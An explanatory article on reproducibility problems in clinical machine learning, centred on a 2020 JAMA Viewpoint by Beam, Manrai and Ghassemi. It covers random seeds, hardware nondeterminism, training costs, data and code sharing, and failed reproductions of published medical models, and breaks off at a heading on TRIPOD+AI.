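# Beam, Manrai and Ghassemi on the reproducibility of clinical machine learning

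## The 2020 article and what it means by "reproducible"

In January 2020 JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, published *Challenges to the Reproducibility of Machine Learning Models in Health Care*, a two-page article by Beam, Manrai and Ghassemi. In machine learning, researchers use an algorithm to work out a rule for predicting something from past examples, instead of writing the rule by hand. The resulting program is called a "model". Beam, Manrai and Ghassemi close by arguing that before a clinic uses such a model, someone should at a minimum reproduce it, and ideally replicate it.

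JAMA published *Challenges to the Reproducibility of Machine Learning Models in Health Care* as a "Viewpoint", its label for short opinion pieces. The three authors report no new experiments or data. Their figures come from other people's studies, so the article depends on its reasoning and the eight works it cites. The journal corrected the article four days after putting it online because it misnamed one guideline and had an incomplete funding statement.

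When the 2020 article appeared, Andrew Beam was in the epidemiology department of Harvard's school of public health, Arjun Manrai was at Harvard Medical School and Boston Children's Hospital, and Marzyeh Ghassemi was at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. Beam is now chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, a start-up that develops AI for scientific discovery, and is on leave from an associate professorship at Harvard, according to a February 2026 notice for Harvard's *Biomedical Informatics Entrepreneurs Salon*. He is a founding editor of NEJM AI, a journal on medical AI from the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The launch notice, NEJM Group's *NEJM AI to Educate Clinicians About Artificial Intelligence Applications in Medicine* (2023), lists Beam and Manrai as deputy editors. Manrai has since become senior deputy editor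 and is an assistant professor at Harvard, according to Harvard Medical School's *Arjun Manrai* page. Ghassemi is an associate professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to MIT's *Marzyeh Ghassemi* page.

Beam, Manrai and Ghassemi start from the premise that reproducibility is a minimal condition for new knowledge. They argue that machine learning makes this condition harder to meet than usual because training involves chance and hidden settings, and because the largest models cost a great deal to retrain. Sharing data and code would help, as would fuller reporting. Whether a model improves patients' health is a separate question that they think probably only randomised trials can settle, and in 2020 they saw "scant evidence" of such benefit.

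### How researchers build and test a clinical prediction model

A clinical prediction model uses several facts about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease now or that a particular event will happen later. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) count more than 300 such models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19, and note that very few are in routine use.

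One example is sepsis, a condition in which the body damages its own tissues and organs while responding to an infection. About 270,000 people a year die of it in the United States. Delay in treatment appears to raise the death rate, so an early warning would be useful. Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, describe a public competition to build a warning system. Each entry had to read a patient's record hour by hour and raise an alarm at least six hours before sepsis set in. The record held 40 variables: eight vital signs such as heart rate, 26 laboratory values and six items of background information.

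About the simplest model for this task is a logistic regression. It multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₀x₄₀

It then turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The x's are the patient's measurements, and the b's are the model's parameters, whose values are learned in training. The training program starts with initial values for the parameters, computes a risk for every hour in the old records, compares those risks with what happened to the patients, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the error stops falling. Deep learning models are trained the same way but have many layers of such sums, and may have millions of parameters, while this model has 41. The analyst also chooses settings that control the training, such as the size of each adjustment. Most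 researchers call these hyperparameters, but Beam and colleagues use "parameters" for both.

The patients a model was trained on make a poor test of it, because a model with enough parameters and few enough patients can fit chance patterns in its data, which is called overfitting. Collins and colleagues demonstrate this with the records of 20,207 patients from a trauma trial. They predicted death within 28 days from 14 variables, ten of which were noise, and measured discrimination, which is how well the scores separate patients who died from those who lived. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained on all the data reached an AUC of 0.815. When the team trained models on small samples and tested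 them on those same samples, the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was on average far too high.

Internal validation tries to correct this inflation without collecting data from new patients. The most common method is to hold back part of the data, train the model on the rest and test it on the held-back part. Collins and colleagues advise against this in most cases because a random split leaves less data for training and too little for a reliable test, though they accept that it may be the only option for very large models. They prefer methods that reuse all the data. In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into, say, ten groups, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, then repeats this until each group has been the test set once. In bootstrapping, the analyst draws patients at random, with replacement, to make a new sample of the same size. The analyst then builds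 a model on that sample and records how much better it scores there than on the original data. The average gap over several hundred rounds estimates the inflation, and the analyst subtracts it from the original model's score.

A doctor needs a model to be well calibrated as well as good at discrimination, because a model can rank patients well and still give every one of them twice the true risk. If a model is well calibrated, about one in five of the patients it gives a 20 per cent risk of sepsis will develop it. All these procedures draw on a single source of data. IEEE Spectrum notes that machine learning researchers commonly split one dataset, whereas medical communities expect tests on outside data.

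### Reproducible, replicable and correct

Beam and colleagues call a study reproducible if an independent group can obtain the original result using the original data and analysis code. They call it replicable if an independent group collects new data, performs the same experiments or analyses, and reaches the same conclusion.

Beam, Manrai and Ghassemi add that a reproducible study may still be wrong. If the code contains a mistake, a faithful rerun will repeat it. Research on premature birth provided a clear example in the same month. Many groups had used a public collection of electrical recordings from the wombs of pregnant women to predict which women would deliver early, and had reported near-perfect results. A team at Ghent University, in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020), reproduced such results and traced them to a step performed at the wrong point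 in the analysis.

The collection holds only 38 recordings from early deliveries and 262 from the rest. Analysts often even out such numbers by over-sampling, or adding artificial records that resemble the rare ones. Here they would need 224 artificial records, all derived from the same 38. Over-sampling does little harm if it is done after the data are split and only on the training set. The analysts in question over-sampled before splitting, so the model was tested on near-copies of records it had been trained on. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) reports that 11 papers were reproduced and gives early over-sampling as the most likely cause of their scores.

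Rerunning those analyses and comparing the final number would only have confirmed it. The Ghent team also went through the steps in order and found the fault there. So reproduction does more than the definition implies, provided that the people doing it read the code as well as run it.

Replication requires neither the original data nor the original code. Beam and colleagues describe its purpose as seeing how far the original finding extends to new settings and populations, which requires data from new patients. A team in another country could replicate a sepsis study by gathering its own hospital records, writing its own program and testing whether that program can also predict sepsis six hours ahead. Because the team would not rely on the original code, it would depend more on a written description of the original work that is complete enough to follow.

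### Rerunning a study, repeating it, and testing its model

People often confuse three things that a second team might do. It can rerun the original code on the original data, which tests reproducibility. It can repeat the whole study on new data, including training, which is replication. Or it can test the finished model's predictions on new patients, leaving every parameter unchanged, which is external validation, a term the Viewpoint does not use. *Reporting performance of prognostic models in cancer* states that external validation requires the model to keep the same variables and coefficients, which are the b's in the formula above.

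Beam and colleagues define replication for a study, but they close by asking for the replication of a model. A team that repeats a sepsis study ends up with a second model, with different parameters. If the second model succeeds, that is good evidence that hourly records contain early signs of sepsis, but only indirect evidence about the particular model a hospital is about to install. The hospital needs external validation of that model. A model may also fail in a new hospital even though the study behind it was sound, and retraining it on local records may fix it.

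The sepsis competition shows how much this can matter. Reyna and colleagues released 40,336 patient records from two hospital systems for training. They kept back another 24,819, some from the same two systems and some from a third whose records no team had seen. The organisers scored each program on its usefulness, with credit for early alarms and penalties for late, missed and false ones. The programs generally did much worse in the third system. Their rankings on this score agreed almost perfectly between the first two systems, with a correlation of 0.949, but the correlation between either of those systems and the third was about zero.

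Rankings by AUC, however, did carry over, with correlations of about 0.94, possibly because AUC does not depend on the cut-off at which a program raises its alarm. A cut-off that works well at two hospitals may work poorly at another. Rerunning the code on the public records would not have revealed any of this.

The field uses "reproducibility" and "replication" loosely enough to mislead a careful reader. Vector Institute's *Machine learning for healthcare presents new challenges to reproducibility* (2020) describes replication as applying the same methods to different data, then quotes Ghassemi's warning that a doctor elsewhere could run "that same model" on local data and "get very different results". Her example is a failed external validation. Collins and colleagues use "reproducibility" to mean how well a finished model performs on new patients who resemble the original ones, which doesn't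 involve rerunning any code.

### Bias in observational data

Beam and colleagues call replication "often the ultimate goal", and they think it matters most for observational data, the records that hospitals produce during routine care. Almost all machine learning studies in medicine use such data. No one designed the records for research, and they reflect what doctors chose to measure and for whom. Beam and colleagues write that a model trained on them could "operationalize this bias" by turning past habits into rules for treating new patients.

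The competition's definition of sepsis illustrates this worry. Reyna and colleagues counted patients as septic only if they showed signs of failing organs and doctors had taken blood cultures and given antibiotics for at least three days. A patient whose infection nobody suspected was therefore recorded as not having sepsis. If doctors at one hospital were slow to suspect infection in some group of patients, a model trained there would learn to give that group low risks. It would then not raise alarms for them, and the doctors would have one more reason not to look for infection. The organisers found that programs that had picked up one hospital's habits of data collection tended to do badly in the unseen hospital system.

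Replication can expose a bias peculiar to one place, because a study at a second hospital with different habits will give a different result. But if doctors everywhere overlook the same patients, a second study will repeat the first one's error.

### Old obstacles and a changing field

Many obstacles to reproduction and replication are older than machine learning, and Beam and colleagues name five of them. One is confounding, where an unmeasured factor produces a misleading association. For example, if the sickest patients all go to a ward whose monitors read slightly high, a model may learn to recognise the monitors. Another is multiple hypothesis testing. An analyst who tries enough variations will find one that looks good by chance, and Collins and colleagues warn of researchers who split their data repeatedly until they get a test result they like. To limit this, the sepsis organisers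 allowed each team only ten scored entries in the official phase and one run on the full hidden data, but they still had to disqualify teams that had secretly worked together.

The remaining obstacles are randomness in the analysis, incomplete documentation, and restricted access to data and code. Reyna and colleagues go further than the Viewpoint on documentation. They consider it nearly impossible to describe a machine learning program adequately in a research article, so they gave prizes only to teams that published their code. Patient privacy makes access especially difficult in medicine.

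When the Viewpoint appeared in 2020, most deep learning in medicine was image recognition. Those models were fairly small, and Beam and colleagues judged that other groups could easily reproduce them on ordinary computers. They expected models that handle text to be useful in the clinic, and thought medical researchers might have to reproduce these "in the near future". By 2026 Manrai was a senior author of a study that compared OpenAI's language model o1-preview with two attending physicians at diagnosing emergency-room patients. Two other physicians judged the diagnoses without knowing which came from the model, and Fortune (2026) reported that they favoured the model's.

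## Why retraining the same model can give a different result

Beam and colleagues warn that reproducing another team's model can be hard, "perhaps even prohibitively so", even for someone who has all the data and code.

### Settings that nobody chose

Analysts usually train a model by calling a routine from a software library, choosing a few settings and leaving the rest at the library's defaults. Beam and colleagues point out that these defaults act "silently" and differ between libraries, and even between versions of the same library. Suppose the script for a sepsis model does not specify when training should stop. If one version of the library stops after 100 passes through the records by default and the next version after 1,000, two researchers with different versions can run the same script and get different parameters.

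Beam and colleagues don't measure this effect, but a study they cite on another point does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used two public versions of one learning algorithm, with the same settings, to control simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, a running figure, the first version averaged 3,576 points and the second 1,046. On Hopper, a one-legged figure, the first averaged 2,021 and the second 2,965. The versions differed in details that articles often leave out, so the warning about unstated choices looks well founded.

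### Where chance enters training

A program could go through every patient record before each small adjustment to the parameters, but that would be slow. In stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for deep learning, the program draws a small random batch of records, adjusts the parameters to fit that batch a little better, and draws the next. For the logistic regression described earlier, each adjustment is:

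new bⱼ = old bⱼ − η × (average of (p − y)xⱼ over the batch)

Here p is the predicted risk, y is 1 if the patient developed sepsis and 0 if not, and η is the step size, a hyperparameter. If the model predicted too low a risk for a septic patient, p − y is negative, and the update raises the weights on that patient's high measurements. Every batch contains different patients, so each one moves the parameters in a slightly different direction. In a neural network, the program also sets the initial parameters at random.

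The random numbers come from a formula that turns one starting number, the random seed, into a long sequence. The same seed always gives the same sequence, and therefore the same initial parameters and batches. If the user doesn't set a seed, the system often takes one from the date or time.

Beam and colleagues write that a retrained model will have different parameters each time. That is true of stochastic gradient descent, but some training methods involve no randomness. An ordinary logistic regression has one best set of parameters, and a method that uses all the records at every step will reach it whatever the seed. A deep network has many about equally good solutions, and the seed helps determine which one the program finds.

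### How much the seed matters

According to Beam and colleagues, one study found that changing the seed could inflate a model's estimated performance "by as much as 2-fold". That study, by Henderson and colleagues, was not about medicine. It examined reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from the rewards. The team trained a program to make HalfCheetah run ten times, changing only the seed, then split the ten training runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, which means that chance would rarely produce so large a gap. Henderson and colleagues plot the gap but do not state its size, so Beam and colleagues may have read the factor of two off the graph.

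Five runs per group are too few for much confidence in such a test. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two groups of five runs of the same algorithm on HalfCheetah and got a "significant" difference (p = 0.031). They advise at least 20 runs just to estimate how much the results vary.

The effect may also be smaller in clinical models. In reinforcement learning, a program's early actions determine what it experiences next, so a bad start can perpetuate itself, whereas a sepsis model learns from the same records whatever the seed. Even so, *Stabilizing Machine Learning for Reproducible and Explainable Results* (2024) repeats the twofold figure in nearly the same words in a passage on random forests, which combine many decision trees.

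The variation measured recently on medical data is far smaller. *ECG-LabWAS* (2026) describes a model that looks for signs of abnormal laboratory results in heart tracings. Over three seeds, its AUC averaged 0.615 on one dataset, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.004, and 0.625 on a second, with a standard deviation of 0.002. *Nanopath* (2026) reports standard deviations of about 0.002 and 0.0004 for two models that read tissue images, whose scores were around 0.6. The variation can be larger when the seed also decides who is in the test set. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning models* (2025) used seeds in this way, and the median accuracy of a model for brain recordings ranged from about 82 to 85 per cent.

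A model's overall accuracy can stay steady across retraining while its predictions for individual patients change a lot. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained several kinds of model 100 times each on fixed data, changing only the seed. One of these, a neural network with 33,841 parameters trained on 500 simulated patients, classified 73.3 per cent of test patients correctly, and that figure hardly changed between runs. But for patients whose true risk was between 40 and 50 per cent, the middle 95 per cent of the predictions spanned about 14 percentage points. Any two of the retrained networks put such a patient on opposite sides of the decision threshold about 6 per cent of the time.

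Miller and Blume conclude that the seed can matter about as much as drawing a new set of training patients, but it mattered less in their figures for these simulated patients. The span was 14 points when only the seed changed and 49 points with new training patients each time. When they trained on 5,000 patients, the spans were 9 and 15 points. Network size doesn't fully explain the variation. A plain logistic regression trained on 5,000 patients by stochastic gradient descent had a span of more than 10 points, while the same kind of model trained without randomness gave each patient the same risk every time.

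They then used real records from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments in which 7 per cent of patients died within 30 days. The neural network's risk predictions again varied more than those of logistic regression. Much of the variation was among patients whose risk was well above the decision threshold of about 7 per cent, so it would not necessarily have changed anyone's treatment.

A hospital that installs one trained model will get the same risk estimate for the same patient data every time. But that estimate depends partly on the random seed, a number the developer may have picked without thought. Averaging the predictions of several models retrained with different seeds would reduce this dependence.

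Seeds also give analysts a way to flatter their results. Take an invented example in which a model's AUC varies from seed to seed along a bell curve, with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of ten runs will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

0.80 + 1.54 × 0.02 ≈ 0.83

If the analyst publishes only that run, along with its seed, the result is reproducible, because anyone who uses the same seed will also get 0.83. People who use other seeds will get 0.80 on average. If the standard deviation were 0.004, as in *ECG-LabWAS*, that run would beat the average by only about 0.006. Henderson and colleagues found published work in reinforcement learning that reported only the best two, three or five runs.

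The remedy is to report the average and spread of results over several seeds, which medical researchers do inconsistently. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), a study of leukaemia detection, reports both over three seeds for its deep learning models. *Specificity- and Calibration-Aware Breast Ultrasound Segmentation via Entropy-Guided Boundary Supervision* (2026) uses a single seed and lists this as a limitation.

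### Why a fixed seed is not enough

Setting the seed is necessary to rerun random training exactly, but it is not enough. Beam and colleagues call it "the only way" to ensure that such results are reproducible. However, PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, does not guarantee complete reproducibility across releases or platforms, according to *Reproducibility* (2026), part of its manual. Even with identical seeds, results may differ between an ordinary processor and a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip on which most deep learning runs.

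One cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total, as *Verde* (2025) explains. For example, if a computer that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100. If it adds another 0.4, it gets 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

Different types of GPU split long sums among their small units in different ways, which can produce tiny discrepancies that grow over many adjustments. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained on different types of GPU can have similar accuracy yet make very different predictions, much as Miller and Blume found with seeds. Results can also differ on the same machine. In tests described in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020), the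 standard deviation of 100 random numbers differed between runs on the same GPU system with the same seeds. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also notes that some routines in cuDNN, the GPU software beneath many deep learning libraries, vary from version to version.

To repeat a training run exactly, a second team should use the same seed, library versions and type of chip, and switch on PyTorch's option to avoid routines whose results vary. *Verde* instead offers a library that controls the order of additions across different hardware. But most readers of a medical study do not need an exact match. Beam and colleagues define a reproducible study without specifying how close the second result must be to the first. If the original AUC was 0.800, a rerun that gives 0.801 should surely count. Developers can also publish the trained parameters,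 which lets others check the model's predictions without retraining it.

### What it costs to repeat the largest models

For the largest models, Beam and colleagues see cost alone as an obstacle to reproduction. Their example combines a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with neural architecture search, in which a second program tries hundreds or thousands of designs to find the best. They estimate that reproducing one such model would cost $1 million to $3.2 million, or about three standard grants from the US National Institutes of Health. It would also release 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, about five times what a car emits in its lifetime, and they wonder whether anyone should attempt it.

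The figures come from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), who had not run the search themselves. They based their estimate on a paper by the Google researchers who had, and assumed that every trial used a full-size model. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), whose team included the people who had run the search, corrected the estimate in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. They explained that the search had used a smaller model, which reduced the computation per step by a factor of 2.3, and batches one-eighth the size. The energy estimate was therefore 18.7 times too high for an average organisation. Google's efficient chips and data centre reduced the actual emissions further, to 3.2 tonnes, so the published emissions figure was 88 times too high for the search as Google ran it. Google has an interest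 in a low number, but its researchers' original paper on the search had already reported the smaller model and batches.

The cost in dollars also falls. Patterson and colleagues do not calculate it, but they put the corrected search at 117,780 GPU hours, which would cost about $51,000 to $172,000 at Strubell and colleagues' prices of $0.43 to $1.46 an hour. Strubell and colleagues had listed a similar price, $44,055 to $146,848, for running the search on the type of Google chip that the researchers used. Beam and colleagues quoted only the much higher GPU price.

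Reproducing the final model does not require repeating the search, because Google published the design it found. Patterson and colleagues report that training a medium-sized version took about 15 hours on eight Google chips.

But the broader worry was sound, because single training runs soon cost more than the search. Patterson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 170 times as much energy as the search, and released 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide. They assume 10,000 GPUs running for 14.8 days, which would cost roughly $2.6 million to $8.8 million at Strubell and colleagues' prices. Leading models have grown much larger since, and their developers seldom publish training costs.

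### Base models and repeated questions

Beam and colleagues suggested that researchers could avoid this expense if large technology companies trained a base model and supplied it to them. Researchers could then adapt the model, and reproduce each other's adaptations, at moderate cost. They noted that this was already happening in medical imaging, and the approach has since become common. The model in *ECG-LabWAS* is an adapted base model, and its developers could afford to repeat the adaptation with three seeds.

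This works best when researchers can download the base model and keep a copy. Many language models run only on a company's servers, and the company can change or withdraw them. OpenAI withdrew o1-preview in 2025, for example, so outsiders can no longer rerun the emergency-room study that Manrai helped to lead, even with the same cases and instructions. Outsiders also usually cannot inspect a closed model's training data, so they cannot tell whether it contained the test questions. In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by testing models on 90 unpublished rare-disease cases as well as 518 public exam questions.

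Language models also involve chance after training. A sepsis model with fixed parameters calculates the same risk from the same record each time. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually draws one at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Shyr and colleagues gave every case to three models 100 times under each of five sets of instructions, which produced 912,000 answers, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. They found no correlation between repeatability and accuracy, so a doctor who gets the same diagnosis several times can't take the repetition as a sign that it is right.

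Other researchers have counted how often answers change. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, each model answered the same 237 exam questions twice. GPT-4o gave the same answer both times to 70 per cent of the questions and DeepSeek V3 to 87 per cent. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of work on planning cancer treatment, cites a study of 362 breast cancer patients in which only 32 per cent of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent. It also covers a study on head and neck cancer in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time.

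Total scores can hide these changes, as they do with seeds. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, GPT-3.5 took one exam five times and scored between 60 and 62 per cent each time, but between 21 and 33 per cent of its answers changed from one attempt to the next.

All these models are now old. A study from August 2026, *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation in total knee arthroplasty*, found better agreement on a different task. A model classified 408 items from knee-replacement patients' cases three times. Any two runs agreed on 95.1 to 96.6 per cent of the items, so about one in 25 still changed. Shyr and colleagues note that draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration recommends measuring this kind of variation, which researchers cannot do if they ask a model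 each question only once.

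## Access to data and code, and what papers must report

Lack of access to the data or code is a more common obstacle to reproducing a clinical model than cost. Most clinical models are small enough to retrain cheaply, so cost seldom stops a second team.

Machine learning researchers usually post their papers before peer review, publish their code and work on data that anyone can obtain. Beam and colleagues think medical researchers should do the same "whenever possible". They also suggest that machine learning researchers who move into medicine follow the checklists medical researchers use for what an article must report. They recommend TRIPOD for prediction models, CONSORT for reports of trials and SPIRIT for trial plans.

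### Public datasets and walled gardens

The best-known shared dataset in this field is MIMIC-III, which holds the records of more than 50,000 intensive care admissions at one Boston hospital. Its maintainers removed details that identify patients. To get a copy, researchers must take a course in research ethics and sign a data use agreement. Because they all receive the same records, a second team can run a published program on them and check whether it gets the same results. Beam and colleagues write that with such data another team can redo a result and improve on it "within days or weeks". They also list eICU, which covers intensive care in many hospitals, the US health survey NHANES, and UK Biobank.

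Many hospitals cannot release their records even on these terms. For these cases, Beam and colleagues propose a "walled garden", in which the records would stay on a private network and the journal's reviewers would sign a data use agreement before logging in. The reviewers could then run the submitted code on the real records and compare the output with the manuscript before the journal decided whether to publish. Beam and colleagues suggest this for projects with implications for public health, presumably because doing it for every paper would be too much work. They do not discuss who would pay for the network or the reviewers' time.

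The sepsis competition used a similar arrangement in reverse, with the organisers running the teams' programs on hidden records. So bringing code to private data is practical, at least when someone has the money and staff to organise it. A walled garden is also limited because only the reviewers get in, so a reader who doubts the result a year later has to trust that the reviewers checked it properly.

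In *The PLOS ONE collection on machine learning in health and biomedicine*, Celi, Citi and colleagues (2019), four editors including Ghassemi, required authors to share data and code "as far as possible". That wording leaves a lot of room for authors who do not want to share.

### How often researchers share

Ghassemi was also the senior author of a large audit of data and code sharing, *Reproducibility in machine learning for health research* (McDermott, Wang and colleagues, 2021). The team manually assessed 511 papers from machine learning conferences held between 2017 and 2019 against a list of criteria. Some papers were about health, and the others were about computer vision (programs that interpret images), language processing or machine learning in general.

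McDermott and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reproducibility. A result is technically reproducible if the same code and data give exactly the published numbers, which is roughly what Beam and colleagues mean by "reproducible". It is statistically reproducible if it holds when random choices change, such as the seed or the split between training and test patients. It is conceptually reproducible if it holds under new conditions that the claim covers, which is close to what Beam and colleagues call replication. Broader claims are harder to reproduce conceptually, because a model for "intensive care patients" has to work in more places than a model for one ward.

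Rerunning 511 studies would have been a huge task, so the team recorded signs that each kind of reproducibility was possible.

| Share of papers that… | Health | Computer vision | Language processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| used a public dataset | 55% | over 90% | over 90% |
| released their code | 21% | 39% | 48% |
| reported how much their results varied | 44% | 21% | 32% |
| used more than one dataset | 23% | 80% | 58% |

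Health papers ranked last on every measure except reporting variation, on which they ranked first. McDermott and colleagues attribute the shortage of public data mainly to privacy. They also warn that, with so few public datasets, the field as a whole can overfit to the same Boston patients if hundreds of teams develop models on them, even if each team keeps its own test set separate.

Later accounts have misreported two of these figures. IEEE Spectrum's *Machine Learning Faces a Reckoning in Health Research* gives 55 per cent as the share of health papers with both public data and released code, but that share cannot be higher than 21 per cent. *A critical moment in machine learning in medicine* (Ciobanu-Caraus, Aicher and colleagues, 2024) gives 23 per cent as the share of papers with data from several institutions, but McDermott and colleagues counted papers with several datasets, which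 can come from the same hospital.

The audit covers machine learning conferences, so medical journals may do better or worse. It also counts code as released whether or not it works, and McDermott and colleagues warn that released code may not run, may omit critical details or may produce different results. An earlier version, *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues, 2019), found that only 13 per cent of health papers released code. It sampled fewer papers and different years, so the rise to 21 per cent in the later audit is not good evidence of progress.

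*Applications of machine learning for computer-aided diagnosis of Parkinson's disease* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a newer review, found that seven of 117 papers published between 2010 and 2024 provided source code, or 6 per cent. Many of these papers are older than those in the 2021 audit and they come from different places, so the two percentages can't show a decline. But the Parkinson's papers give little sign that sharing has become normal, and privacy does not explain why. Of the 24 brain-imaging papers, at least 15 used the same public collection of scans, yet only two came with any code. Zhang and colleagues were denied access to one of the two links, and the other led to only part of the program.

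### Rebuilding studies from what their authors wrote

If the data are public and the code is not, a second team has to work from the written description. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, tested how well this works. They collected 28 published studies that had used MIMIC to predict which intensive care patients would die. Because some studies reported several analyses, with different time windows or definitions of death, there were 38 experiments. For each one, the team applied the article's rules for including patients and counted those who remained. They did not ask the original authors for help, because they wanted to know what could be reproduced from the articles alone.

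The published and rebuilt samples came from the same hospital's records, so their sizes should have been close. In about half of the experiments, the rebuilt sample was at least 25 per cent larger or smaller than the published one. The biggest gap, 11,767 patients, was in a 2015 study led by Ghassemi, which reported 10,202 patients although its stated rules produced 21,969.

Many of the articles left out basic details, such as the minimum length of stay, the age at which a patient counted as an adult, and how they handled patients who returned to intensive care. Some rules were too vague to apply. "Excluded patients missing data" could be read in many ways, whereas a programmer can code "at least 1 heart rate observation". Even "medical intensive care patients" has two meanings in the records, because a patient under the medical team's care may be in another team's unit.

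A rebuilt sample could be about the right size and still contain the wrong patients. One study of deaths in the year after discharge had 31,244 patients and the rebuilt version had 29,572, but 12 per cent of the original patients died, compared with 25 per cent of those in the rebuilt version. Johnson and colleagues think the original researchers had excluded everyone who died in hospital and considered this too obvious to mention.

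The number of patients matched exactly in only seven experiments. Four of these used a ready-made set of 4,000 patients from a 2012 competition, and three drew a random sample of a fixed size, so a match was more or less guaranteed. One of the closest matches among the other experiments came from a study whose first author had described the patients at length in a doctoral thesis. Three of the 28 articles had open code.

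The field is probably less reproducible than these results suggest, because Johnson and colleagues had already excluded two studies whose rules were too complex to rebuild. But some of the mismatch comes from small differences between MIMIC-III and the older version of the database that many of the studies used.

The choice of patients also affects which model appears to be best. Johnson and colleagues trained two standard models on each rebuilt sample without tuning hyperparameters. Logistic regression equalled or beat the best published result in 64 per cent of cases, and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, did so in 82 per cent. Because the patients differed, a reader could not tell whether a higher AUC came from a better model or from patients whose outcomes were easier to predict, so these results do not prove that the published models were no better than simple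 ones. One remedy is to share the code that selects and prepares the data, which was the purpose of *The MIMIC Code Repository* (Johnson, Stone and colleagues, 2017).

Zhang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the performance of five published Parkinson's models, one each for voice, walking, handwriting, brain recordings (EEG) and MRI scans. They concluded that three of the five could not be reproduced.

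The two worst failures were the two without code. The EEG model's published accuracy was 98 per cent, but the rebuilt model reached only about 62. The article described the structure of the network but not how it was trained, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the original team started from a network already trained on other data. The MRI model's accuracy fell from 90 per cent to 57, and its AUC from 0.91 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. That article also described the structure but left out key details of the implementation. Without the code, nobody can tell whether the original result was wrong or the second team guessed wrongly about a missing step.

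The third failure was the walking model, which did come with code. Its accuracy dropped from 95 per cent to 87, probably because the published hyperparameters were incomplete. The handwriting model also came with code, but without a record of which people were in the test set. On one of its drawing tasks it fell from 92 per cent to 79, a bigger drop than the walking model's. Zhang and colleagues still counted it as reproducible, because some other random split would have given the published figure. That seems too generous, since a result that depends on finding the right split fails McDermott and colleagues' statistical test, even if it passes their technical one.

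Only the voice model reproduced perfectly, with 100 per cent accuracy both times. But all 28 people in its test set had Parkinson's disease, so a program that gave everyone that diagnosis would have scored the same. The test also could not measure how often the model would diagnose healthy people with the disease. This is a clear example of Beam and colleagues' warning that a reproducible study may still be wrong.

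### The dispute over Google's breast-screening model

In January 2020, the same month as the Viewpoint, researchers at Google Health reported in *Nature* that their model was better than trained radiologists, in certain settings, at finding breast cancer on X-rays. They did not release the code. That October, Haibe-Kains, Greene and colleagues (2020) replied in the same journal that the study's lack of code and details of method "undermines its scientific value". More than two dozen researchers signed the criticism, including, according to MIT CSAIL's *Op-ed*, Joelle Pineau, who co-wrote the study of random seeds that Beam and colleagues cite. John Quackenbush, one of the organisers, said in a statement from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health that models, code and data must all be available for independent validation before doctors use such a system on patients.

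The Google team defended itself in McKinney, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2020), *Reply to: Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. They argued that releasing data widely changes the balance of risk and benefit for the patients, so institutions have to think carefully about when and how to do it. They added that large collections of medical images linked to breast cancer outcomes are rarely open to everyone. They had already explained in their original article that the code relied too heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware to be worth releasing.

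McKinney and colleagues have a good case for not releasing their data. Nobody can take back a patient's scan once it is public, and a hospital that shared its images for one project did not agree to make them public. A walled garden would have addressed much of this worry, since reviewers could have examined the images without anyone publishing them.

The defence of withholding the code is weaker. Code for training a model need not contain any patient's data, so privacy is not a reason to withhold it. Rerunning the analysis would have been difficult because the code would not run outside Google, but other researchers could still have read it and looked for mistakes, as the Ghent team did with the premature-birth studies. With the trained parameters, other hospitals could have tested the model on their own patients, which would be more useful for a screening programme than an exact rerun.

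### What TRIPOD+AI requires

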